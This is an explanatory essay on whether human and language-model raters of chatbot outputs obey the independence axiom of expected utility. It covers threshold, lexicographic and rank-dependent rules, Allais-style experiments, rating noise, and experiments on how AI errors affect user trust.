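*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers what someone who thinks an act is absolutely forbidden should say about a chance of committing it. Rejecting any chance would forbid nearly everything, and a ban that required certainty would almost never apply, so the natural compromise is a probability threshold somewhere in between.

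In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári suggested that the easiest way for people to specify a problem they want solved is usually to set one objective to maximise and others that limit what the system may do.

A threshold rule might reject any model with more than a 2% chance of an unacceptable output and rank the rest by average quality. In this example, A and B are policies instead of single replies. Policy A has higher average quality but a 1% chance of an unacceptable output, while policy B has no such chance. If the unacceptable output C replaces a share q of each policy's outputs, the total risk becomes q + (1 − q) × 1% for A and q for B.

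| Chance of C mixed into both | Risk of A | Risk of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0% | A wins on quality |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1% | A wins on quality |
| 1.5% | 2.49% | 1.5% | B wins because the rule rejects A |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10% | The rule rejects both |

A, B and C stay the same, but the preference reverses once the chance of C passes about 1.01%, because C's failures and A's own 1% together then exceed the limit. The preference disappears once the chance of C passes 2%.

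The result in the last row depends on how the developer views rejected models. If the developer considers them all equally bad, the preference disappears and independence fails. A developer who won't compare rejected models violates completeness. One who ranks them by risk will still prefer B, so the reversal persists at 10% and beyond.

If A and B are single acceptable replies, as in the warfarin example, a threshold rule can erase the preference but can't reverse it. Neither reply adds any risk, so both mixtures have the same chance of C and cross the limit together. A reversal requires two options that differ in risk even without C, as whole models usually do.

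A harmless C can also reverse a preference. Suppose policy D is better than B on average but has a 3% chance of an unacceptable output. The rule rejects D, so B is preferred. If each is mixed half-and-half with a harmless third policy, D's risk falls to 1.5%, so the D mixture passes and is preferred for its higher average quality. Bowling and colleagues use a case like this to show that constraints can violate independence. Their agent has one reward to maximise and another whose average must not be negative. It prefers an option that meets this requirement to one that doesn't, but the preference reverses when both are mixed with a third option that meets it.

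A threshold rule can also rank a mixture above both of the policies it combines, which violates independence. Suppose the rule rejects a policy that has an average quality of 0.95 but fails 5% of the time, and accepts B, which has an average quality of 0.8 and never fails. Using the first policy for 40% of replies and B for the rest gives a failure rate of 2%, which the rule allows, and an average quality of 0.86, so the rule ranks the mixture first. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that, for this sort of reason, the best policy under a constraint may have to choose its actions at random, while under a lexicographic rule at least one of the best policies never randomises.

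Threshold rules also violate continuity. If a policy is better than B and has exactly the 2% chance of C that the rule allows, adding any further chance of C puts it over the limit, so no mixture of that policy with C is better than B.

A threshold rule with a limit of zero behaves much like a lexicographic rule. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the two on a robot-style planning problem, where an agent must reach a target and the direct path crosses an unsafe region. Both rules choose a detour around the region, while a finite penalty for time spent inside leads the agent to cut through. But if every path had to cross the region, the threshold rule would reject them all, and the lexicographic rule would choose the path with the least exposure. The agent's choices therefore reveal which rule it follows only when every option includes some chance of C, which is also when independence matters.

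#### Small risks that add up

Huemer's objection to limits is that two acceptable risks can combine into an unacceptable one. Suppose a developer considers two changes to a model that never fails, and each would independently spoil 1.5% of replies. Either change alone is within the 2% limit, but together they spoil 2.98% of replies, which exceeds it. A developer who assessed the changes separately could approve both and end up with a model that breaks the limit. It also matters whether the limit applies to each reply or to several together. A model that fails on 1.5% of replies meets a limit of 2% per reply, but someone who asks it two questions has a 2.98% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

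Smith proposes using a limit differently, by ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below it and then applying the lexicographic rule to what remains. The idea comes from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, who argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that people can give some considerations absolute priority and still make sensible decisions about risk. This permits the drive to the pharmacy, but it brings back the reversal. With a limit of 1%, a policy that fails 0.8% of the time counts as perfectly safe and can be preferred to B for its quality. If a 1.5% chance of C is added to both, neither risk is small enough to ignore, so B is preferred because it is safer.

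Smith acknowledges that cutoffs make the theory less stable, and language models make this problem worse. A chatbot can give the same dangerous advice in a thousand wordings. If a 10% chance of C is spread evenly across them, each wording has a probability of 0.01%, and applying the cutoff to each wording separately would exclude all of them. The developer has to apply the cutoff to dangerous advice as a class and decide which outputs belong to it.

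### Distorted probabilities

None of the rules so far misjudges a probability. In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, people multiply utilities by distorted weights. Sort the outcomes from best to worst. The best one gets the weight w(p₁), the next gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on down the list. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the function

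w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 from people's choices between money gambles. With this value, a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26 and an 80% chance gets 0.61. *Aspirations as reference points* describes the general pattern as overweighting small probabilities and underweighting moderate and high ones.

Suppose one policy always gives an adequate answer, worth 0.75. Another gives an excellent answer, worth 1, 80% of the time and a useless one, worth 0, otherwise. The second policy is worth w(0.8) × 1 = 0.61, so the first is preferred.

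Now mix a 75% chance of a worthless answer into both. The first policy gives an adequate answer 25% of the time, and the second gives an excellent one 20% of the time:

w(0.25) × 0.75 = 0.29 × 0.75 = 0.22

w(0.20) × 1 = 0.26

The order has reversed. Someone who maximised expected utility would have chosen the second policy both times, by 0.80 to 0.75 and then by 0.20 to 0.1875. The distortion changes the first choice because it weights certainty so heavily. Going from 100% to 80% cuts the weight by 39%, while going from 25% to 20% cuts it by only 10%. Even an 8% chance of a worthless answer under both policies is enough to reverse the order, with the second policy ahead by 0.558 to 0.555.

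The third output, C, affects the preference through its probability, not through how bad it is. Suppose the common 75% consists of dangerous answers worth −100 instead of worthless ones. The value of both policies falls to about −71, and the second still leads by 0.04. If C is the worst outcome in both mixtures and has the same probability in both, it contributes the same amount to each and cancels out.

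The theory retains this part of independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay in favour of dropping the full axiom, describes the weaker condition, comonotonic independence, as independence restricted to gambles that rank outcomes in the same order. Replacing a worthless common outcome with a dangerous one preserves that order, but replacing it with an excellent one does not. If the common 75% consists of excellent answers, the policy with adequate answers is again preferred, by 0.89 to 0.79. The essay suggests the opposite effect, that someone with a large safety net can take more risk with the rest. So people can agree that the common part of two gambles matters and still disagree about which gamble it should favour.

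Rank-dependent utility can't reverse a preference between two single replies. In the warfarin example with u(C) = −100, a 10% chance of C gets a weight of 0.29, which puts the value of each mixture far below its expected utility. The mixture with A still scores higher, at −28.12 against −28.26. As with the threshold rule, a reversal requires at least one option to be a gamble before C is added.

### When C makes A less useful

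In all these examples, A is worth the same whichever policy produces it, but that assumption may be wrong. Someone who knows that a chatbot sometimes tells people on warfarin to take as much ibuprofen as they like has good reason to doubt its other medical answers, including the correct ones.

Suppose A is worth 1 to a person who believes it and 0.6 to a person who doesn't. B is worth 0.8 either way, because it only prompts them to ask someone else. If adding a known 10% chance of C to both makes the person disbelieve A, the mixture with A scores 0.9 × 0.6 − 10 = −9.46 and the mixture with B scores 0.9 × 0.8 − 10 = −9.28. The developer now prefers the mixture with B.

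The developer's apparent reversal doesn't violate independence. They prefer a trusted A to B, and B to a distrusted A. The mixture contains a distrusted A, a different outcome from the one in the original comparison, so the axiom doesn't rule out the switch. Distrust could also make the preference disappear, because if users ignore everything the chatbot tells them, it hardly matters which answer it gives.

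Several experiments have found that people lower their opinion of an AI system after seeing it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell modestly, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At the success rate participants had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five.

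When an AI system makes errors on one type of question, people can come to distrust its answers to other types too. In an experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on an AI system's answers to trivia and maths questions. After it gave confident wrong answers to one type of question, their bets on the other type also fell, by a little over half as much. But *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) finds that people are unlikely to change their minds about a model's arithmetic after seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. It also finds that a wrong answer to an easy question makes people doubt the model on a harder one, while a right answer does little to reassure them. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference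 in the bids.

People also have to realise that C is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. So C should affect trust much more in a rater who has read that C is dangerous than in a patient who has simply received it.

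A rater who prefers A to B, but prefers B to A when each is mixed with an unacceptable output C, may have violated independence or may just think less of A when it comes from an unreliable model. To separate these explanations, a study can ask the rater to compare A and B again after telling them that the model sometimes gives C but won't this time. If they now prefer B, distrust can explain the reversal. A study could also use a coin toss to decide whether the user gets the model's reply or a dangerous text from another source. The user has to see the result, because not knowing the source would still give them reason to doubt a correct answer. Explaining why the model sometimes gives C may also reduce distrust. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after it made an error, but trusted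 it more once they knew why errors happened.

A separate check on trust matters because, without one, someone could redescribe A after every reversal to reconcile any choice with the axiom.

### Which axioms each rule keeps

In this table, "erases" means that a person who preferred A to B no longer prefers either mixture.

| What "unacceptable" means | Independence | Continuity | What the same chance of C in both options can do |
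|---|---|---|---|
| C has a very low finite utility | Holds | Holds | Narrows the gap |
| Each failure costs a fixed penalty | Holds | Holds | Narrows the gap |
| A model pays one charge if it can fail at all | Fails | Fails | Reverses the preference if only one option could already fail |
| C has a utility of minus infinity | Fails | Fails | Erases the preference |
| Lexicographic rule | Holds | Fails | Leaves the order unchanged |
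| Threshold rule | Fails | Fails | Erases the preference, or reverses it if the options already differ in risk |
| Rank-dependent utility | Fails | Holds | Reverses the preference if A or B is already a gamble |
| C makes people distrust A | Not tested | Not tested | Changes what A is worth, which can look like a reversal |

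## Do people obey the axiom in other risky choices?

Economists and psychologists have tested the independence axiom since the 1950s, nearly always with gambles for money. These experiments are the best evidence on how a human rater would rank mixtures of outputs, although none of them had participants read a chatbot's answers. Many participants reverse their preferences when experimenters change an outcome that both options share. Researchers still disagree about how many of these reversals reflect real preferences rather than slips or guesses.

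### Allais's two choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test in 1953. In the usual version, someone makes two choices, each between two options whose payoffs depend on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First pair, riskier option | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
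| Second pair, safer option | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second pair, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first pair. In the second, they choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million, because the probabilities seem nearly the same and the prize is larger.

The only difference between the pairs is what the 89 tickets pay, and within each pair they pay the same whichever option you choose. On the other 11 tickets, the choice is always between $1 million for certain (A) and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million (B). Each pair therefore mixes A and B with an 89% chance of a third outcome, C, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain million if

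u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(0)

which is also the condition for choosing the safer option in the second pair. No utilities can justify switching. Economists call the switch the Allais paradox or the common-consequence effect.

### Mixing in a chance of nothing

Allais proposed a second test, the common-ratio problem, which is closer to the warfarin example because its first choice doesn't involve C. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, people first choose between A, $3,000 for certain, and B, an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice mixes a 75% chance of nothing into both options of the first, which reduces the 80% chance to 20%.

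Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) quote the results in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. In the first choice, 80% of participants preferred A. In the second, 65% preferred the mixture with B. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% must have switched, because the two groups add up to 145% and so must overlap by at least 45%.

Rank-dependent utility can produce both effects because it gives certainty so much weight. But the $1 million and the $3,000 are also the only options that can't leave you with nothing, so people may choose them to avoid that outcome. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) separates the two explanations by adding a pair in which neither option has a certain result and only one can pay nothing. It found support for an aversion to getting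 nothing, and little or none for an attraction to certainty. People with this aversion resemble the developer who subtracts a fixed penalty from any policy that can fail at all, which violates independence.

### How often the effects appear

The same three economists reanalysed data from decades of these experiments in Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, and Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), *How common is the common-ratio effect?* In the common-ratio data, they compared how many people switched in the usual direction with how many switched in the opposite direction.

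| | Allais's problem | Common-ratio problem |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the experiment | 81 | 143 |
| Observations | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Usual effect | 46.9% of versions | 59.4% of versions |
| No effect | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

Researchers have called the Allais paradox "fragile". Experimenters can make either the common-consequence effect or the common-ratio effect appear, disappear or reverse by changing the details. For the common-ratio effect, the most important detail is the chance of playing the original gamble, with nothing won otherwise. Lowering that chance from 25% to 1% raises the share of people showing the usual pattern by about 13 percentage points. The effect is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one.

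Describing each option as a simple list of probabilities, instead of in stages, raises the share by 21 points. A description in stages might say that you have a 75% chance of getting nothing, and that otherwise you get whichever of A and B you chose. The staged description probably makes it easier to see that the 75% chance is the same whichever option you choose. Large imaginary prizes also make the effect more common, while large real prizes seem to make it rarer, though the estimate for real prizes is less certain.

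### What noise can do

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a 2005 argument by the economist Graham Loomes that such errors could produce some common-ratio effects, because mixing in a common outcome makes two options harder to tell apart.

Suppose every rater values A at 2 points more than B and chooses according to the logistic rule in the Bradley-Terry model. About 88% will choose A. If the raters instead choose between a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, and the same lottery with B in place of A, the gap in expected utility falls to 0.2. Only 55% will then choose the lottery with A, even though every rater's underlying preference obeys independence.

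Counting individual switches doesn't solve the problem. If a rater's errors on the two questions are independent, the chance of choosing A and then the mixture with B is 0.88 × 0.45, or about 40%. The chance of the opposite switch is 0.12 × 0.55, or about 7%. A researcher who compared these numbers would report a strong common-ratio effect in a group where nobody's preferences violate the axiom. Some of the effects in the table above could have arisen this way.

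Noise of this kind cannot turn a majority into a minority. If A is better than B, the gap between the two mixtures stays above zero however likely C is, so more than half of the choices should favour the mixture with A. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, support for the safer option fell from 80% to 35%, which this noise cannot explain if everyone has the same utilities.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend counting an effect only when the majority switches its choice. They prove that, under a wide range of assumptions about noise, this test doesn't wrongly reject expected utility. When they applied it to the 143 common-ratio experiments, 41% showed the usual effect and 7% the reverse.

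The majority's choice can still reverse if people have different preferences. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A by 2 points and the other third prefer B by 20. Given a choice between A and B, 59% choose A. When both options are changed to include a 90% chance of C, the first group splits almost evenly, while 88% of the second group still choose the mixture with B. Only 41% of all raters then choose the mixture with A, although every rater's preferences obey independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss a similar case, in which two-thirds of people choose A and one-third choose its mixture.

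Under the logistic rule, a person's chance of choosing the mixture with A is at least half their chance of choosing A, because mixing keeps the chance above 50% for someone who prefers A and raises it towards 50% for someone who prefers B. If 80% of a group choose A, at least 40% should choose its mixture. Kahneman and Tversky's 35% is only five points below that.

If we assume only that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time, most of the published results are compatible with expected utility, but almost any other results would be too. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on someone who distorts probabilities and therefore violates independence. The test based on this assumption detected the violation in 3 of them, and the majority test detected it in 9,727.

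### Asking for values instead of choices

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid the noise problem by asking people for amounts of money as well as choices. For example, what certain payment would be as good as an 80% chance of $100? And what payment, received with a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $100? Under independence, the two answers should be the same.

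In an online experiment, the valuations of 900 participants showed no systematic difference in the direction of the common-ratio effect. The same participants also made ordinary pairs of choices, and the results showed how noise could create the effect in people whose valuations showed no sign of it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to the experiments and found the usual effect in 10% of them and the reverse in another 10%.

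They object that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose someone's utility for money is its square root. An 80% chance of $100 then has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as $64 for certain. If the person misjudges that utility by half a point in either direction, they answer $72.25 or $56.25, which average $64.25. In the second question, the payment arrives a quarter of the time, so the same half-point error changes the payment's utility by two points. The answers become $100 and $36, which average $68. The averages differ even though the person obeys the axiom.

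In this example, noise creates a common-ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But less noise in the second question could create a reverse effect, which might hide a real common-ratio effect. Comparing the number of people who gave a higher answer to each question, rather than the average answers, would solve the problem here, but it can fail if a person's errors on the two questions are related.

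Another working paper, *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, presents evidence against the noise explanation. It uses a method that separates each person's preferences from noise, and finds that some people's preferences violate independence in both of the ways Allais described.

Some of the disagreement is about which gambles to test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one person who distorts probabilities and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The person's choices reversed in the usual direction in only 383 (10.5%). Experimenters will therefore usually miss the effect if they pick gambles arbitrarily, and will make it seem more general than it is if they pick gambles to produce it.

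### Away from the classic gambles

In a later paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of gambles on 2,102 people. In one of their examples, A is $27 for certain and B is a 90% chance of $35. Each can be mixed with a 90% chance of C:

- If C is nothing, people choose between a 10% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35.
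- If C is $27, they choose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing.

Comparing the original choice with the first mixture tests for the common-ratio effect, and comparing the two mixtures tests for the Allais effect. Comparing the original choice with the second mixture, where the gamble is 90% A and 10% B, tests whether people prefer a blend to both A and B, which independence rules out.

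They used 20 combinations of probabilities and relied mainly on valuations. Both classic effects appeared when the probabilities were close to those in the classic problems. Over much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest, the Allais effect reversed, and people liked blends. Neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives, including the usual versions of rank-dependent utility, predict this pattern.

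Individuals also varied a great deal. The most common combination of the three results accounted for only 15% of observations, and the researchers attribute about half of the variation in valuations to real differences in preference and the rest to noise. These results give little reason to expect that a developer could correct an average score for violations of independence with one formula that suits most people, or even most gambles.

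### Do people want to obey it?

People might violate the axiom by accident and want to correct their choices once they understand it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 participants, mostly students. They explained six axioms, including independence, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. Participants could let a rule determine their choice, possibly for real money, or choose for themselves. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule.

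In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of participants accepted independence and 14% accepted its opposite. Participants then made choices selected to provoke violations, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated it at least once. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and could change either, both or neither. Across all six axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

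Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but the evidence for independence is weaker. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed their data and compared how often people changed their choices to fit each axiom with how often they did so to fit its opposite. Only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives had a clear advantage over their opposites. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence alone, in which 75% of people accepted the axiom and 25% accepted its opposite. People who had broken the rule they accepted changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. They may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer rather than to obey independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may not recognise violations of the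 more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the experiment in ways that gave people more reason to reject the axioms. They removed the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the axioms look better by comparison. They also chose gambles in which following an axiom could lead to regret. All 237 participants in their main analysis could reconsider their choices, whether or not they had accepted the axiom.

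The researchers tested branch independence, the part of the axiom that Allais's problem challenges. Under this rule, if two gambles have the same chance of the same payoff, replacing it with the same new payoff in both shouldn't change which gamble you prefer. About 40% of participants accepted the rule, and about 40% violated it at least once. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person later accepted the axiom and corrected their choices, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and continued to violate it. Across branch independence and three other axioms, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

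Only about half of the participants fell into a clear category overall. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made mistakes and 52% intentionally violated at least one. These figures combine four axioms and come from gambles chosen to tempt people into violations, so they don't measure how many people reject independence in general.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Herweg and colleagues cite work by Humphrey and Kruse, who found that people often kept violating the axiom after receiving arguments about their own choices. This supported a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, which had only 29 participants and no real payments. But when Benjamin and colleagues (2021) presented the same choice both as a simple gamble and in stages, people tended to revise their answers towards independence. The result may depend on how researchers identify a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*,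 Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of doing this and found that the methods identified different choices as open to improvement.

### From money to text

In these gambles, the bad outcome is usually winning nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues excluded common-ratio experiments that involved losses or outcomes other than money, so we can learn little from their figures about how people respond to a chance of serious harm. People may dislike a chance of dangerous medical advice much more than a chance of winning nothing, but the money experiments don't measure how much more.

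The probabilities differ too. The common-ratio effect is strongest when the bad outcome shared by both options is very likely. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, it disappeared in the gambles where that outcome was least likely. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one user in a thousand is much closer to those gambles than to one with a 75% chance of winning nothing. This makes a common-ratio reversal less likely, unless people treat harm differently from a missed prize.

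Raters' circumstances might make violations more common. A rater who compares two medical policies doesn't suffer if the advice is wrong, so the stakes are large but hypothetical. Such stakes make the common-ratio effect more likely in money experiments. The question's wording would also matter. A rater might answer differently if told that each policy has a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice than if told that a separate fault will affect one user in 100, whichever policy the developer chooses.

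Most of the evidence is also about gambles that people play once. Blavatskyy and colleagues left out conditions in which participants would play the same gamble 10 or 100 times, so their figures are more relevant to a user who asks one question than to a developer whose model will answer a million questions.

Finally, everyone in a money experiment can agree that $4,000 is better than $3,000, but raters often disagree about which of two texts is better, and some feel much more strongly than others. In such a group, noise can reverse a majority even if everyone obeys the axiom. To find out whether individual preferences had changed, experimenters working with text would need to ask each rater several times about both the original outputs and the mixtures.

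## Has the axiom been tested on preferences over model outputs?

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which human raters choose between two outputs, and then between lotteries that mix each output with the same third one. The closest experiments ask people to compare whole models, and they test other assumptions. Researchers have tested the axiom on language models, which increasingly stand in for human raters, but the questions were mostly about money, and a model could often answer them by arithmetic.

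### What a comparison of two outputs leaves open

Suppose two raters both rank the clear warfarin answer (A) above the vague one (B), and B above the dangerous one (C). The first rater judges policies by their average score. The second rejects any policy with more than a 2% chance of C. If we show them pairs of single outputs, they will agree every time. If we then give both A and B a 10% chance of being replaced by C, the first rater still prefers the mixture with A, while the second rejects both. Ordinary preference datasets never include comparisons between such mixtures, so we can't use these datasets to tell the two raters apart.

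The same is true of anyone whose comparisons are transitive. We can number the outputs in order of preference, and someone who judged gambles by averaging those numbers would obey independence. Someone else could give the same answers but violate independence by applying a threshold whenever chance was involved.

How often people choose each output tells us more, but it doesn't settle whether the axiom holds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that noisy comparisons can reveal how far apart two options score, while error-free ones reveal only their order, but it treats preferences over lotteries separately. Suppose a rater picks a clear answer over a vague one 73% of the time, and the vague one over dangerous advice 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the three outputs scores of about 4, 3 and 0. If the rater also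 chose between lotteries by expected score, they would be indifferent between a policy that always gives the vague answer and one that gives dangerous advice a quarter of the time and the clear answer otherwise, which hardly anyone would be. The scores describe how consistently the rater picks one text over another, which need not match the risks they would accept. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise notes that preferences over definite outcomes support only an ordinal utility function, and that explaining risky choices requires preferences over lotteries.

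It doesn't help if the systems under comparison sometimes produce C. Suppose raters pick A over B 80% of the time and always reject C. One system gives A and the other gives B, except that each has a separate 10% chance of giving C. If we draw one output from each system and count two dangerous outputs as a tie, the first system wins

0.81 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.743

of the comparisons. The fall from 80% to 74% is pure arithmetic. It would happen whatever the raters thought of a system that fails one time in ten, because they only ever see two texts.

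### What comparisons can test

Comparisons can test transitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, counts a violation when a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among language models acting as judges, the violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that preferred A to B and B to C, then chose at random between A and C, would violate transitivity half the time.

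Repeated choices allow stricter tests. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. These conditions then apply to how often they choose A over C:

| Condition | Required rate for A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry formula | About 90% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models violated the middle condition by more than noise could explain, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. In one example, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

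Human preferences can form cycles too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when different qualities matter in different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. But pooled data can show a cycle even when no individual's preferences are circular. If a third of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. One person can produce the same pattern by changing their mind. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) therefore tests weak stochastic transitivity alongside a model in which a chooser draws a new transitive ranking each time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites 2011 research on people which found that gross violations of transitivity are rare after allowing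 for noise.

Whitfill and Slocum offer a different kind of evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula. Their raters put a price on the better output in more than 25,000 pairs. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the formula implies these amounts should follow a logistic curve, but the actual amounts were more tightly bunched. This evidence is weak because the formula assumes that errors in judging a single pair are logistic, while their curve combines thousands of different pairs and so also reflects how much the pairs really differ.

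A rater's preferences can fit the Bradley-Terry formula without satisfying independence, or satisfy independence without fitting the formula. For example, a rater's choices between single outputs could fit the formula perfectly even if the rater violates independence by using a threshold rule for mixtures. Another rater could satisfy independence by judging every policy by its average, but make errors that don't fit the formula.

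### Choosing between whole models

Whitfill and Slocum's experiment comes closest to directly testing the axiom with human raters. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, raters said which model's output they preferred and how much they would pay to get it instead of the other. They then said which model they preferred overall.

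Two training methods used the answers about single prompts to predict the overall choice. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, used only which output won. A modified version, CDPO, used the amounts. Each method could pick any blend that gives the first model's outputs with probability θ and the second's otherwise. If each model always gives the same output to a prompt, CDPO chooses θ so that

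β log(θ / (1 − θ)) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

where wᵢ is what the rater would pay for the first model's output on prompt i, with a minus sign if they prefer the second's. CDPO therefore puts more weight on the first model exactly when the three amounts add up to more than zero. DPO puts more weight on whichever model wins on more prompts.

A method succeeded if it favoured a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other one.

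| Method | Success in all 401 cases | Success in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO (adds up the amounts) | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO (counts the wins) | 83.29% | 33.33% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because both methods succeeded when a rater liked the models equally, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, adding up the amounts identified the rater's favourite 32 times and counting wins did so 4 times.

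This is good evidence for one part of the case for average reward. The raters mostly behaved as if a large improvement on one prompt could outweigh small losses on two others, and the sum of the amounts they named predicted their choices well. It would probably predict less well in a fresh experiment. There were only five raters, and they named their prices before choosing a model, so they may have chosen whichever model fitted those prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results. The prices were hypothetical, although they cite a review of earlier studies to argue that real and hypothetical prices are not very different.

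Adding up the amounts picked the wrong model in 39 cases, and counting wins picked the same wrong model in 35 of them. Some raters may have made mistakes. Others may not have been adding at all, perhaps because one terrible output put them off a model. Asking the same raters again would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The experiment doesn't test independence, although its blends were mixtures in the sense the axiom requires. Raters compared only the two original models, never two blends, and no dangerous output was common to both options. Whitfill and Slocum assume the axiom throughout and suggest, as future work, inferring preference strength from lottery choices.

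Adding a fourth prompt would bring their design closer to a test. Suppose both models give the same good answer to it, and the researchers then replace that answer with the same dangerous one in both. If a model's value is the sum of its values on each prompt, which follows from the four axioms by their theorem, the replacement shouldn't change which model the rater prefers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argued that mixing two text generators with the same bad one could erase a preference between them. In their example, neither of the two generators ever produces offensive language, and one is better than the other. Mixing each with a third that does produce it may make both unusable, so that people no longer prefer one to the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say this violation of independence often occurs in practice, but they didn't test the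 example on raters.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment compared two ways of judging text and did not test the axiom. In it, 90 crowdworkers read stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They rated each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. From earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, humans to beat the smallest model, and humans to tie with the largest. The direct estimates matched all five expectations, while the average ratings matched only two.

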